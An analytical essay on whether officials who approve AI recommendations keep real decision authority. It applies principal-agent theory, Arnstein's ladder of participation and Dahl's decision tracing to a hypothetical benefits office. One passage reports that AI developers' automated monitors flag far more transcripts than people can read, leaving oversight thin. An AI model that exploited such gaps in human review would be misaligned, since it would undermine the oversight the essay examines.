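# Measuring whether people keep decision authority when institutions use AI

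## What it means for a person to decide when an AI recommends

Public agencies, insurers, hospitals and courts often let an artificial intelligence (AI) system recommend, rank or draft, and have a person approve the result. This is commonly called *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must act, usually by approving, before the AI output takes effect. Institutions adopt it largely to keep people in charge of decisions. Whether it does so in a given place is an empirical question, and an outsider such as an auditor, a judge or the person who received the decision often has little evidence beyond a record of who approved what.

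In a hypothetical welfare office, an AI system reads each benefit application and recommends granting or refusing it. In one year it recommends 2,000 refusals. An officer must press a button before any refusal goes out, and officers confirm 1,960 of the refusals and change the other 40 to grants. The *override rate* for these refusals, the share of AI recommendations that the human reviewer changes or rejects, is 2 percent.

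At least three different kinds of office could produce these figures. In the unread office, nobody opens the files. Officers confirm refusals in batches at the end of the day, and the 40 exceptions are applicants who telephoned before their batch went through. In the matched office, officers read every file and make up their own minds. The developers trained the system on years of these officers' decisions, so it mostly recommends what they would have decided, and in 40 cases they disagreed and changed the result. In the penalised office, officers also read every file, and they believe that several hundred of the refusals are wrong. But every departure from the system's recommendation counts against them at their annual appraisal, so they overrule only the 40 worst cases.

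An applicant would care a good deal about which of the three offices had her file, but the approval record is the same in all of them. Adding names and signatures would not help much. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), a theoretical paper on managers who work with AI, points out that a record can identify who signed without explaining the grounds that person accepted.

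### Formal and real authority

Economists studied a version of this problem before AI was involved. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what is decided. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. In the benefits office, the officers hold formal authority, but who holds real authority is an open question.

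The model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who investigates and proposes. Several projects are possible, and they look alike until someone investigates them. The principal learns what they are worth with probability E, the agent with probability e, and both dislike the effort this takes. The principal gains B from her favourite project. If the agent's favourite goes ahead instead, her expected gain is αB, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the two parties' interests agree.

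An informed principal simply picks the project she prefers. An uninformed one can do nothing, which yields zero. She can pick blindly, which is worse than nothing, because some of the projects are very bad. Or she can approve what the agent proposes, which yields αB on average. Since α is above zero, she approves. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and in their model it is the best she can do with what she knows. Her expected payoff is

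u = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of her own investigating. The middle term covers the cases in which she knows nothing and the agent knows something. There the agent has real authority without any formal authority.

The principal investigates until (1 − αe)B, the value of a little more effort, equals its marginal cost. That value falls as α or e rises, so she checks less when her adviser shares her aims and is well informed. If a system has given good advice for two years, the officers who use it have a sound reason to spend their time on other work, and they lose real authority without anyone having decided that they should.

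A principal with many subordinates has less attention for each, and one with a short deadline makes only a cursory check. For example, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that automated monitors at the AI developer Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. The researchers argue that AI produces so much work, so quickly, that reviewers must either rubber-stamp it or hand the review to more AI.

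The model also shows why the approval record is weak evidence of who decides. Suppose the agent always has a proposal, E is the chance that the principal is informed, and α is the chance that both parties prefer the same option. The principal overrules only when she is informed and disagrees, so the override rate is E × (1 − α). That rate alone cannot determine both E and α. A reviewer who learns the facts in one file out of five and disagrees with a tenth of those recommendations overrules 2 percent of the total. So does a reviewer who learns the facts in every file and disagrees with one in fifty. Given 2,000 recommended refusals, both reverse 40, but the first leaves 1,600 files to the system and the second leaves none.

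The model does not fit AI recommendations exactly. An AI system has no career or private benefit to pursue, so α has to stand for how closely its recommendations match what a fully informed officer would choose. Any control that officers lose goes in practice to the people who built the system, bought it and set its thresholds. A more serious difference is that the principal in the model bears the consequences of approving a bad recommendation, whereas in the benefits office the applicant does. Confirming a refusal without reading it may therefore be rational for the officer but bad for the applicant.

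A reviewer can also keep some control without being informed. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where some proposals would seriously harm the principal. She can then withhold approval until the agent shows that the proposal is not one of them. Similarly, officers who cannot investigate 2,000 files could still decline to confirm any refusal that comes without supporting evidence.

The model's assumption that the principal can always overrule fails in the penalised office. Its officers have the formal right to decide and know enough to do so, but the manager's appraisal rule deters them by penalising them for using that right.

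### What silence can mean

Political scientists have debated a similar ambiguity in the relationship between the United States Congress and the agencies it oversees. Congress seldom holds oversight hearings and reviews agency budgets and appointments only superficially, and many of its members know little about what the agencies do. Many observers concluded that the agencies ran themselves. In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, Weingast and Moran (1983) tested this conclusion against the alternative, that Congress controlled the agencies, using the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency.

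*The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), the researchers' own short account of their work, sets out the rival interpretation. Congress can reward agencies through their budgets, influence appointments long before the confirmation hearing, and have its staff monitor agencies informally. It holds public hearings in reserve as a "club behind the door", and the more effective that threat is, the less often Congress has to use it. We would therefore expect rare and superficial hearings whether nobody controls an agency or Congress controls it very well.

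Counting hearings could not separate the two theories, so Weingast and Moran looked at whether the agency's behaviour moved with its overseers' preferences. They measured those preferences by the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group, gave to senators' voting records. The scores alone predicted 82 percent of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. Weingast and Moran found a sign of influence that counting interventions would have missed. Between 1964 and 1976, when the members of the Senate subcommittee in charge of the FTC had higher scores, the agency brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a favoured consumer law, and a smaller share under an older law protecting small businesses.

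When an agency's decisions shift with Congress's preferences, that is weaker evidence of congressional control than it looks. In a 1987 critique, summarised in Wikisum's anonymous study notes, *Moe*, the political scientist Terry Moe objected that such work shows how congressional control might operate but assumes that it does. President Nixon was another possible source of the FTC's activism. He had appointed two successive chairs who cleared out patronage staff and made the agency activist, and Congress largely went along. When two things change together, a third party may be influencing both. An auditor who found that the benefits system's recommendations shifted along with its officers' opinions would have to check whether a ministry circular had changed both.

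Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone who measures real authority by counting overrulings must correct for self-censorship, because a subordinate who knows that a proposal will fail does not make it. In the benefits office, this matters mostly for interpreting the 1,960 confirmations, because retraining the software has a similar effect. If the developers feed the officers' corrections back into the system, it gradually stops recommending the refusals that officers would have reversed. The override rate then falls because the officers' judgement has shaped the recommendations, so the low rate in the matched office reflects their influence.

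Officers can also adjust to the system. A new officer who has never assessed an application without a recommendation on the screen may learn from the system what a weak application looks like. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a useful test, which is whether the person could, in principle, have formed the same judgement by independent means. Years of rising agreement might come from the system adapting to the officers or from officers adopting its standards.

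### What a reviewer needs in order to decide

Baum and Laux also give the most exact definition of a human in the loop: a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. By this definition, the officers of the unread office are fully in the loop, since the office cannot send a refusal until one of them clicks. But Baum and Laux note that someone who must click "approve" every time can do so without any real judgement. This is *rubber-stamping*, or approving without a review that could have changed the result. In September 2026, a UK parliamentary committee likewise said that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*).

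Rubber-stamping in this sense differs from deliberate restraint. Aghion and Tirole describe superiors who know the facts and would have chosen differently, but accept their subordinates' choice on a minor matter so that the subordinates keep taking initiative. These superiors give up a decision they could have made, whereas the officer who never opened the file did not know enough to make one.

It also differs from *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence. The model's rational principal defers because she has no evidence of her own. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a survey by the European Union's data protection supervisor, cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside an AI system's suggested classification. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, even among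 experienced readers. Another concern is therefore a fourth office, where officers read everything and feel free to disagree, but adopt the machine's recommendation without noticing its influence. They would describe their work the same way as officers in the matched office.

About five requirements recur in this literature for a reviewer's approval to count as a decision. The reviewer needs information, competence, time, permission to disagree, and a chance to act while the result can still change. Legislators have begun to write some of these requirements into law.

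To decide on an AI recommendation, a person needs more information than the recommendation and a summary. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI, counts approval as substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate. It also notes that whoever controls which evidence and alternatives come up can shape a decision without any right to approve it, which is called *agenda-setting*. For example, an officer who sees only the system's summary of an application can judge only what the summary includes. Adding an explanation does not reliably solve this problem. In another experiment that the EDPS reports, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with the help of a machine-learning system, and their choices got worse when a wrong recommendation came with a limited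 but easily understood explanation.

It is hard to ensure that people are competent to check an AI's recommendations. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted in 1983 that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. A benefits officer is perhaps better placed than most to do this, since a person can learn the rules of entitlement and apply them to a file. But that skill needs practice, and an officer who only confirms recommendations gets little of it.

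People who lack the time to check a recommendation often also lack permission, in practice, to reject it. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax data against welfare records between 2016 and 2019, employees were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices. The EDPS reports that many of them processed the notices without proper review because managers had set volume targets. No rule forbade them from looking more closely. The EDPS also describes operators who avoid overriding a system for fear that it will prove right, and a European Commission study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, in which participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when those interests were only implicit. If an outsider had asked any of these people whether they were allowed to disagree, they would probably have said yes.

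The last requirement, that the person reviews the recommendation early enough to change the outcome, is the easiest to overlook. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who get involved only once the annual report is finished, when they can do little except accept it. In other settings, the harm comes before the review. If a system picks out a suspect and the police make an arrest, a human assessment that leads to release the next morning corrects the record too late to prevent the arrest. In the benefits office, it matters whether the officer clicks before the refusal letter goes out or after the payment system has closed the claim.

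These five requirements make it possible for a person to decide, but meeting them does not show that anyone did. Officers in an office that meets all five could still simply follow the AI's recommendations. A missing requirement is stronger evidence that no one decided, because a reviewer with forty seconds and no access to the file cannot have reviewed it. Ben Green's criticism of government oversight policies starts from the gap between what these policies assume reviewers can do and what the evidence suggests they can do.

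### Who determined it, whether it was right, and who answers

People arguing about human oversight often confuse three questions: who determined the outcome, whether it was right, and who answers for it. The answer to one doesn't settle the others. If officers approve a system's recommendations without reading them, and the system refuses only people who really are ineligible, the outcomes are right but the officers determined none of them. Officers with complete control can also be wrong most of the time. An institution therefore can't show who made its decisions by reporting how accurate they are.

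In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) distinguish *role responsibility*, the duties an operator holds, from *causal responsibility*, the operator's actual contribution to what happens. They use information theory to measure causal responsibility as an average over the situations the person and the machine may face. In their analysis of autonomous weapons, the human's share of causal responsibility is often low, even when the human performs major functions. One reason is that an operator may have full authority to override the system and still have little effect on the spread of outcomes.

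The matched office is an example of this. If an automatic "confirm" replaced its officers, 1,960 of the 2,000 results would stay the same. By that measure, the officers make almost as little difference as those in the unread office. But if they had disagreed with 500 refusals, 500 applicants would have received the benefit. That could not have happened in the unread office, because nobody there had formed a view. Real authority seems to depend on whether the reviewer was in a position to judge and what would have happened if they had judged otherwise, but an approval record lists only what did happen.

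Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person whose name is on an approval is often the wrong one to hold responsible, even though that person seems the natural choice. In a highly automated system, Elish suggests, the nearest human operator may take the moral and legal blame for a failure over which they had limited control. The operator would then shield the technology from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

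One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, which misled them into shutting off pumps that the automatic safety system had rightly started. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe but had kept the reactor running. The front page of the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish objects that the blame did not extend to the designers of the control room and the managers of the plant, who had at least as much control over what happened, though she does not claim that the operators did nothing wrong.

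Elish's cases are accidents, in which an operator has to act in a hurry on bad readings. Routine approval is slower, but it probably makes the problem worse because it produces a signature for every decision. Suppose an applicant appeals against the penalised office and a court finds the refusal unlawful. The file shows which officer confirmed the refusal and when, but not the appraisal rule. *Executive Judgement* proposes that answerability should be proportional to influence and control, and notes that four different people may commission a system, maintain its evidence, approve its use and act on its output. Dividing the blame that way requires knowing how much control each of them had, and the officer's name on the file is not evidence of that.

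## The Model Cities programme and the ladder of participation

In the 1960s, United States federal law required cities to involve residents of poor neighbourhoods in planning. Cities offered committees, meetings and signatures as proof that they had done so, but many residents concluded that none of it affected the plans. In *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, a federal adviser, ranked these arrangements by how much power they gave residents. Her ladder became planners' standard way of telling a real share in a decision from *tokenism*, which means giving people a visible part in it without power to change it.

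The requirement for residents to participate began with the antipoverty programmes of 1964, which had to secure the "maximum feasible participation of the poor". According to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Model Cities*, private and nonprofit organisations ran most of these programmes, relatively free from political control, and mayors grew tired of this. Model Cities followed in 1966, partly in response. It paid for the renewal of poor neighbourhoods in 150 places, and the money went through city hall. The U.S. *Demonstration Cities and Metropolitan Development Act of 1966* made "widespread citizen participation" a condition of funding, but the same section required the city's governing body to approve the programme, so the council could always win a disagreement with residents.

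Arnstein saw how cities met this condition while she was chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in 1967 and 1968 (Gaber, 2019, *Building "A Ladder of Citizen Participation"*). The American Planning Association's *Building That Well-Known Ladder of Citizen Participation*, a summary of Gaber's article, traces the ladder to a HUD bulletin that she and her colleagues based on their observations and on interviews with programme directors. So the ladder classifies cases she knew from her work, and she describes it as "designed to be provocative".

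### The eight rungs

An arrangement's place on the ladder depends on how much power residents have over the final plan. Arnstein calls the two lowest rungs nonparticipation, because officials use them to educate or "cure" the participants.

The first rung is *manipulation*. In Arnstein's example, an antipoverty agency asks a neighbourhood council to sign a proposal for a centre that will house doctors, welfare workers and employment specialists under one roof. Nobody tells the signatories that the centre, which will cost $2 million a year, will only refer people to the same waiting lines across town. After signing, they learn that the old agencies now turn away anyone without a slip from the new centre. On the second rung, *therapy*, officials treat a complaint as a sign that something is wrong with the person who makes it. A young doctor at a Pennsylvania hospital sent a father home with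 his seriously ill baby, who died that afternoon. When the father complained to the board of the local antipoverty agency, the board invited him to child-care classes and did not investigate the hospital.

The next three rungs are degrees of tokenism. Arnstein illustrates *informing* with a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, where elected residents discussed where to put six small playgrounds. Black representatives pointed out that four were planned for the white half of the neighbourhood and two for theirs. A city official answered with a long technical account of land costs, which most residents did not understand, and they endorsed the plan. She illustrates *consultation* with a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, where officials asked 300 residents to raise their hands if they favoured a health clinic, and called this participation in planning. On the fifth rung, *placation*, residents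 get seats but can be outvoted, or they sit on committees that may advise indefinitely while officials judge whether the advice is feasible. Arnstein puts most Model Cities programmes on this rung or lower.

Residents begin to hold power at the *partnership* rung. Philadelphia wrote an application of more than 400 pages and asked community leaders to endorse it at a hastily called meeting. The leaders threatened a protest, won a couple of weeks to read it, and proposed their own section on citizen participation, which the city adopted word for word. This section gave the residents' organisation, the Area Wide Council, five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month. No plan could go to the city council until the residents had reviewed it and settled any differences with the city.

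Under *delegated power*, residents have the dominant say over a programme. The New Haven neighbourhood in the show-of-hands example later formed a corporation, which received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant and held 11 of the 21 seats on the board. Under *citizen control*, the top rung, residents run an institution themselves, ideally with no intermediary between them and the source of funds. One of Arnstein's examples is a farmers' cooperative in Selma, Alabama, which had about $1 million in federal grants and an elected board of two poor black farmers from each of ten counties.

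### What moved residents up

Philadelphia's residents had more power than Providence's, and attendance does not explain the difference, since almost all the Providence representatives went to three to five meetings a week. The cities differed in ways that an outsider could check in a contract or a set of minutes. New Haven's residents had enough votes to pass a plan, while Philadelphia's lacked the votes but could hold a plan up. The Philadelphia residents' budget paid community leaders $7 a meeting and funded their own organisers and planners, whereas the expert who explained land costs in Providence worked for the city.

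Philadelphia's residents could also propose plans, which gave them some control of the agenda. Arnstein shows why this matters with surveys in which poor housewives said they most wanted small playgrounds. Most of the women did not know what their other options were. Arnstein suggests they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free prepaid health insurance was possible. The surveys recorded their answers correctly, but whoever left out the insurance had already influenced the result.

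Arnstein counted about 15 of the first 75 cities as having reached some significant degree of power-sharing with residents. She does not define "significant", so another observer might have counted ten cities or twenty. In all but one of the 15, angry residents had forced the city to negotiate. The exception was Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city hall offered to share power. No Model City qualified as citizen control, because the city council kept the final say. Arnstein also quotes a harsher assessment from a private firm that advised residents in the northeast. The firm found truly shared decision-making in practically no Model Cities structure, and called residents the eventual "rubber stamp" for plans that staff had written.

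The partnership in Philadelphia was already collapsing when the article appeared in July 1969. HUD had objected in May to the residents' large role in running the programme. The city's administrator, Goldie Watson, submitted a revised plan on 9 June, stating that she had prepared it "without the participation, review or endorsement" of the Area Wide Council, and the city let the council's contract lapse at the end of the month. The council sued. An appeals court sided with it in 1970 and again in *North City Area-wide Council v. George W. Romney* (1972), in which Judge Biggs ordered the city to reinstate it. The court held that the law entitled residents to participation, negotiation and consultation on major decisions, but not to a veto. By then the city had carried on without the council for years, and the legal fight had wrecked the council.

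Arnstein had written that partnership works only as long as both parties find it useful, and in this case the stronger party stopped doing so. Even so, the law that replaced Model Cities in 1974 may have been worse for residents. An advisory committee to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights compared the two laws in one state and found that poor and minority residents had fewer opportunities to take part in decisions under the new one.

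### Questions for an official who approves AI outputs

The rungs suggest questions about the benefits officer who confirms an AI system's refusals. An outsider could answer most of these questions from manuals, system logs and staff rules.

| Question | Little power | More power |
|---|---|---|
| What does the officer know before the decision takes effect? | The recommendation and a summary | The whole file, and how often the system is wrong |
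| Does the office tell the officer, ask her, or let her refuse? | Her objection is a comment that a manager may ignore | Nothing goes out while she objects |
| Who sets the options? | The screen offers "confirm" and "change to grant" | She can also ask for evidence or propose another result |
| Who sets the system's rules? | Officers hear of a new threshold by circular | A new threshold needs their agreement |
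| Whose experts explain the system? | The supplier's | Experts the officers have chosen |
| Who pays for a refusal to confirm? | The officer, in time or at her appraisal | The office |
| What happens after she refuses? | She gets coaching | Someone checks the system |
| Who can take these powers away? | Her manager, without notice | Nobody, without a formal change of rules |

The answers can differ between single files and the system as a whole. An officer may be able to veto any refusal that reaches her but, like the Providence residents, have no say over the threshold that determines which applicants the system recommends refusing. An institution that describes only her power over files leaves out the choice of threshold, which may affect more people.

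An officer who is allowed to change a result may not have time to do so. Suppose she has 60 files in an eight-hour day, or eight minutes for each. Confirming a result takes one click, but changing one requires a written justification that takes 24 minutes, which is the time for three other files. If she changes five results, she spends two hours on the justifications alone. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for making applications built on language models accountable, says oversight depends partly on an institution's willingness to bear the burden of an override, which the formal mechanism cannot guarantee. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) likewise calls for explicit tests of whether reviewers can judge independently, including whether the organisation protects them when they do. It uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements where they cannot.

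The question about what happens after a refusal comes from the therapy rung. If an officer often overrules the system and the office sends her for retraining without reviewing the recommendations she rejected, it treats her much as the board treated the father. Sometimes the officer will be wrong, but the office cannot know that without checking the files.

HUD's own 1967 standards are a warning about how to use such a list. They called for residents to have direct access to the decision-making process, enough information for long enough to respond knowledgeably, and the technical capacity to make decisions. A reviewer of AI outputs needs much the same things. But the standards did not require a vote, and Arnstein reports that many mayors took "access" as permission to keep residents in an advisory role. A year later, HUD's staff found that residents were getting superficial information at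 best, and that some did not know they could decline help from city technicians they distrusted.

### Where the comparison fails

Arnstein's residents were trying to get formal authority, whereas the approving officer already has it but may lack real authority. If we placed the unread, matched and penalised offices on the ladder by their officers' formal rights, all three would be on the same high rung, because an officer in any of them can stop a refusal. Another right would not help the officers in the unread office, who need time and a reason to open the files, or those in the penalised office, who need a different appraisal rule. The budget and independent staff in the Philadelphia example are therefore more relevant to these offices than the seats.

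The residents were also planning their own neighbourhoods, whereas the officer decides about someone else. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) objects that research on human oversight usually centres on the operator. Its central question is whether the person subject to the judgement can understand, question and reshape the decision. In the benefits office that person is the applicant, who gets a letter. The officer corresponds to the city official in the Providence story, and could have complete control over the system while the applicant never rises above the informing rung. So a high score on the questions above is evidence that a person made the decision, but it is little evidence of whether the applicant had any influence.

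A less obvious difference is that residents could organise. Arnstein thought partnership worked best when leaders answered to an organised community, and almost all the cities that shared power did so under pressure from one. An officer who wants more time per file has no such community to press for it, though a staff union might.

### Objections to a single scale

Arnstein concedes that neither residents nor officials are a single bloc, and that a realistic ladder might need 150 rungs. She also concedes that some features can appear on any rung. For example, a city may hire poor residents for their skills or to keep them quiet, and its payroll would be the same in both cases. Likewise, the approving officer could have an override button and hold nearly any amount of power.

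Tritter and McCallum (2006) make a more basic objection, that a single scale of power ignores the process of taking part and the different aims people bring to it. *Gradual Voluntary Participation* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) gives some support to the point about aims. It reports interviews with ten people at a European newsroom about how they wanted to take part in its adoption of AI. Some wanted a direct line to the companies that make the tools, and one would take part only if it counted as paid working time. Another said, in effect, that taking part was not a journalist's job. The paper replaces the ladder with a grid that records how deeply a person is involved and how widely, from one newsroom to the whole industry. The grid can describe a journalist who shapes one tool in detail and ignores industry policy without treating that narrow involvement as a failure.

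Ten interviews in one newsroom cannot show how common these attitudes are, but they are probably not rare. The objection is weaker for approvers, though. A resident who would rather stay at home can leave the committee to others, but if an institution relies on an officer's approval as its safeguard, it loses that safeguard when she prefers to be less involved, whether or not anyone pressured her.

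The point about process is harder to answer. The New Haven residents did get a vote of sorts, but officials ran the meeting and nobody from the neighbourhood sat on the stage. Fung (2006) accounts for process by replacing the ladder with three dimensions, which *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) summarises as who participates, how they deliberate and what authority they hold. For the benefits office, this means asking which staff review the files, whether they work alone or discuss the doubtful ones, and what their objection can stop. An auditor can record each answer separately, so that experienced reviewers and good discussion do not hide a lack of authority. The third dimension still covers much of what Arnstein ranked, and it is the one that institutions have most reason to leave vague.

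Others hold that consultation can be valuable without any control, and Arnstein's own article contains the best evidence for this. Planners in Denver assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners dropped the education programme and agreed to set up credit institutions. *Living constitutions* (2026) takes a similar view of public input into the documents that state how an AI model should behave. It places such input at the level of tokenism, but argues that the input can still reveal tensions and add perspectives that experts would miss. It also argues that resolving conflicts between values requires a body with delegated authority.

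Arnstein would reply that Denver's residents had no assurance of being heard. Both sides can be right, because the ladder ranks the power that people can count on, and people sometimes have influence without it. An officer with a secure veto can also have no influence, if she never opens a file. An outsider therefore needs to check separately what an official is entitled to do and what changed because of her. For public consultation, *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that would link contributions to changes in the system.

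### Participation-washing and the AI ladders

Researchers on AI have used Arnstein's ladder mainly to ask whether developers share power with the people their systems affect. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned against "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses the appearance of involvement to legitimise what it was going to do anyway. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation as work includes labelling images and solving website puzzles, which people often do without pay or consent. Consultation is usually a short project such as a workshop, while participation as justice requires a long partnership. The paper is an argument and reports no new data, but its point about building permits closely fits Model Cities. When cities require workshops as a condition of a permit,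 the workshops can become performances whose results the experts ignore.

Two papers adapt Arnstein's ladder to AI. *Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) proposes four tiers of public control. On the lowest, people are consumers who can at most fill in a survey, and on the next, companies take some public feedback into rules that the companies own. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) uses three rungs, which are informedness, consent and agency, and illustrates the obstacles to each with 12 interviews. It holds that nobody can reach a higher rung without the ones below it. This suits the approving officer better than Arnstein's version does, because it places an officer who has the formal right to refuse but has not seen the file at the bottom of the ladder.

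Mushkani's *Voices in the Loop* catalogues 131 participatory AI projects, coding 39 as community-led and only six as public consultation. The catalogue includes only projects whose public documents showed a way for people to influence decisions, so the large apparent improvement on Model Cities may come from how the projects were selected. Mushkani warns against reading the counts as estimates for the whole field. Arnstein's count of 15 out of 75 uses a vaguer criterion but a better denominator, because it covers every city in the first round of grants. Anyone who surveys human oversight of AI will face the same choice between studying the institutions that document it well and studying all the institutions that say they have it.

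Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make the charge that applies most directly to the benefits office. They argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" now works like greenwashing, making a system look safe without disclosing what the human contributes. They advise asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence shows it, and suspecting humanwashing where no effect is evident. This puts the burden of proof on the institution, which seems right because the institution holds the records. But it would also cast suspicion on the matched office, where officers read every file and seldom had reason to disagree. Arnstein's rungs would not remove that suspicion, because they describe what people have the power to do. To find out whether officers used that power, someone would have to follow particular disagreements and see whose view prevailed.

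## New Haven and the tracing of decisions

Political scientists were following disagreements to see whose view prevailed long before institutions used AI. The best-known attempt was in New Haven, a city of about 160,000 people in the late 1950s. Nearly every adult there could vote, but the fifty largest property owners held almost a third of the city's property by assessed value. To find out who actually governed under those conditions, the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl used *decision tracing*, which means reconstructing who proposed, changed, blocked and settled each step of a decision (*Who Governs?*, Dahl, 1961).

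### How Dahl counted influence

Dahl studied three issue areas: the two parties' nominations for office, public education, and urban renewal, in which cities used federal money to buy and clear land their leaders had classed as slums. Nominations settle who holds office, schools took at least a quarter of the city's budget, and renewal involved large sums and affected business directly. Dahl picked particular decisions within each area. According to *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, Domhoff's critical restudy, the eight school decisions ran from 1953 to 1959 and included an eye-testing programme, new procedures for promoting teachers and proposals to spend more on school libraries.

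Dahl and his assistants reconstructed the decisions from observation, official records, newspapers and interviews, and counted each participant's successes. A participant succeeded by getting a policy adopted, whether or not anyone opposed it, or by vetoing someone else's policy. Dahl called the frequency of these successes a "rough test" of influence.

*Methods of Elite Identification* (Hoffmann-Lange, 2018) gives the totals from Dahl's study. Dahl found 50 leaders, of whom 27 had influenced one decision, 20 had influenced several within a single area, and only three had succeeded in more than one area. Of another 1,063 people who had taken part as "subleaders", 32 were active in more than one area. Only 11 of the 50 leaders were on Dahl's lists of the city's leading businesspeople and high society. He concluded that no single elite ran New Haven. Different people led on different matters,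 and after 1953 Mayor Richard Lee held them together in a coalition.

Earlier researchers had mostly asked informants who was powerful. Floyd Hunter did this in Atlanta in 1953 and then for the whole United States. For the national study, he asked national associations to name five top leaders each, then had interviewees rate the nearly 500 people named. The same 100 to 200 men consistently ranked highest. Dahl complained in 1958 that Hunter had never seriously examined specific cases to test his hypothesis, a passage Domhoff quotes. Hoffmann-Lange adds that people seldom know who matters in policy areas outside their own, so a survey of a few informants may reproduce popular images of power.

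If an auditor asked who makes the decisions in the benefits office, the manager, the supplier and the officers would probably all name the officers, because the manual gives them that role. Their answers would be more informative if the auditor asked each person about one file they had handled. Hoffmann-Lange likewise thinks that asking for names works when respondents speak about decisions in which they took part.

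Counting successes alone does not solve the auditor's problem. On Dahl's rough test, whoever controls the AI system has 1,960 successes and the officers have 40 in each of the unread, matched and penalised offices. To tell the offices apart, an auditor needs the kind of material Dahl worked from, which shows what people wanted before the result was known. In the penalised office, for example, an officer may have written "documents look sufficient" in her notes and confirmed the refusal ten minutes later. That file would show that she disagreed with the refusal and lost, whereas the approval record shows only that she consented.

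### The commission that never objected

Mayor Lee set up a Citizens Action Commission of prominent residents to help win acceptance for his renewal projects, and it regularly endorsed his administration's proposals. In a passage quoted in City Ethics' *Winter Reading*, Dahl wrote that these endorsements made the programme look nonpartisan and discouraged criticism of even its boldest parts. But he judged the commission to be passive and nearly powerless, because it neither initiated proposals nor vetoed the mayor's.

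*Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) offers the opposite interpretation of the same record. The commission may have been so powerful, in itself or in what it represented, that Lee never proposed anything it would have opposed. Dahl himself had noted that Lee was particularly good at estimating what the commission would accept. The political scientist Carl Friedrich had named this pattern the rule of anticipated reactions in 1937. The commission's unbroken approval is consistent with both strong control and no control, as are Congress's rare oversight hearings.

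Separating these explanations would require evidence from before Lee submitted anything, such as an abandoned plan or a memo warning that the commission would not accept a certain site. For the benefits office, the nearest equivalent is the developers' log of changes to the system.

A falling override rate may mean that the developers adapted the system to the officers' corrections, or that they bypassed the officers. Suppose officers used to reverse most refusals that rested on a late document, and the developers responded by letting the system close late applications automatically, before any officer saw them. The override rate would fall because those cases no longer reached the officers. An auditor would have to find out what now happens to people whose documents arrive late.

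Hoffmann-Lange points out that tracing can also give credit to the wrong person. Someone who visibly takes part in a decision may be acting for an absent superior. For example, an officer who reverses a refusal because her supervisor phoned her would count as having vetoed it.

Baldwin defends Dahl in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, noting that initiating and vetoing was only one of six measures of influence in Dahl's book, and that Bachrach and Baratz ignored the other five. In 1957 Dahl had defined power more broadly, as the extent to which A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. He revised this definition in 1976, partly to accommodate anticipated reactions. So the critics had found a weakness in one of Dahl's measures, but perhaps not in his idea of power.

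An auditor applying Dahl's definition of power has to ask what the officer would have done without the system. That is the right question, but no approval record can show the answer. In his 1957 article *The Concept of Power*, Dahl warned that a definition capturing the ordinary meaning of power would be hard to apply in research, so researchers would need workable substitutes. Problems start when researchers forget that they are measuring a substitute.

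### Cases that nobody sees

Bachrach and Baratz mainly argued that people also exercise power by keeping matters from coming up for decision. They called the results of such agenda-setting *nondecisions*. A researcher who studies only decisions will miss this use of power, and the more completely an issue is kept off the agenda, the less evidence there is to trace.

Dahl found that hardly anyone outside the school system and city hall had taken part in the eight decisions about New Haven's schools, and no leading businesspeople had. But school spending depended on a Board of Finance whose members the mayor appointed, overwhelmingly from business. According to Domhoff, the board recommended a tax rate that the elected aldermen could raise but not lower, and drew up budget estimates that they could cut but not increase. Bachrach and Baratz observe that Dahl discussed taxes in general terms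 without examining the board's decisions or their effects on the schools.

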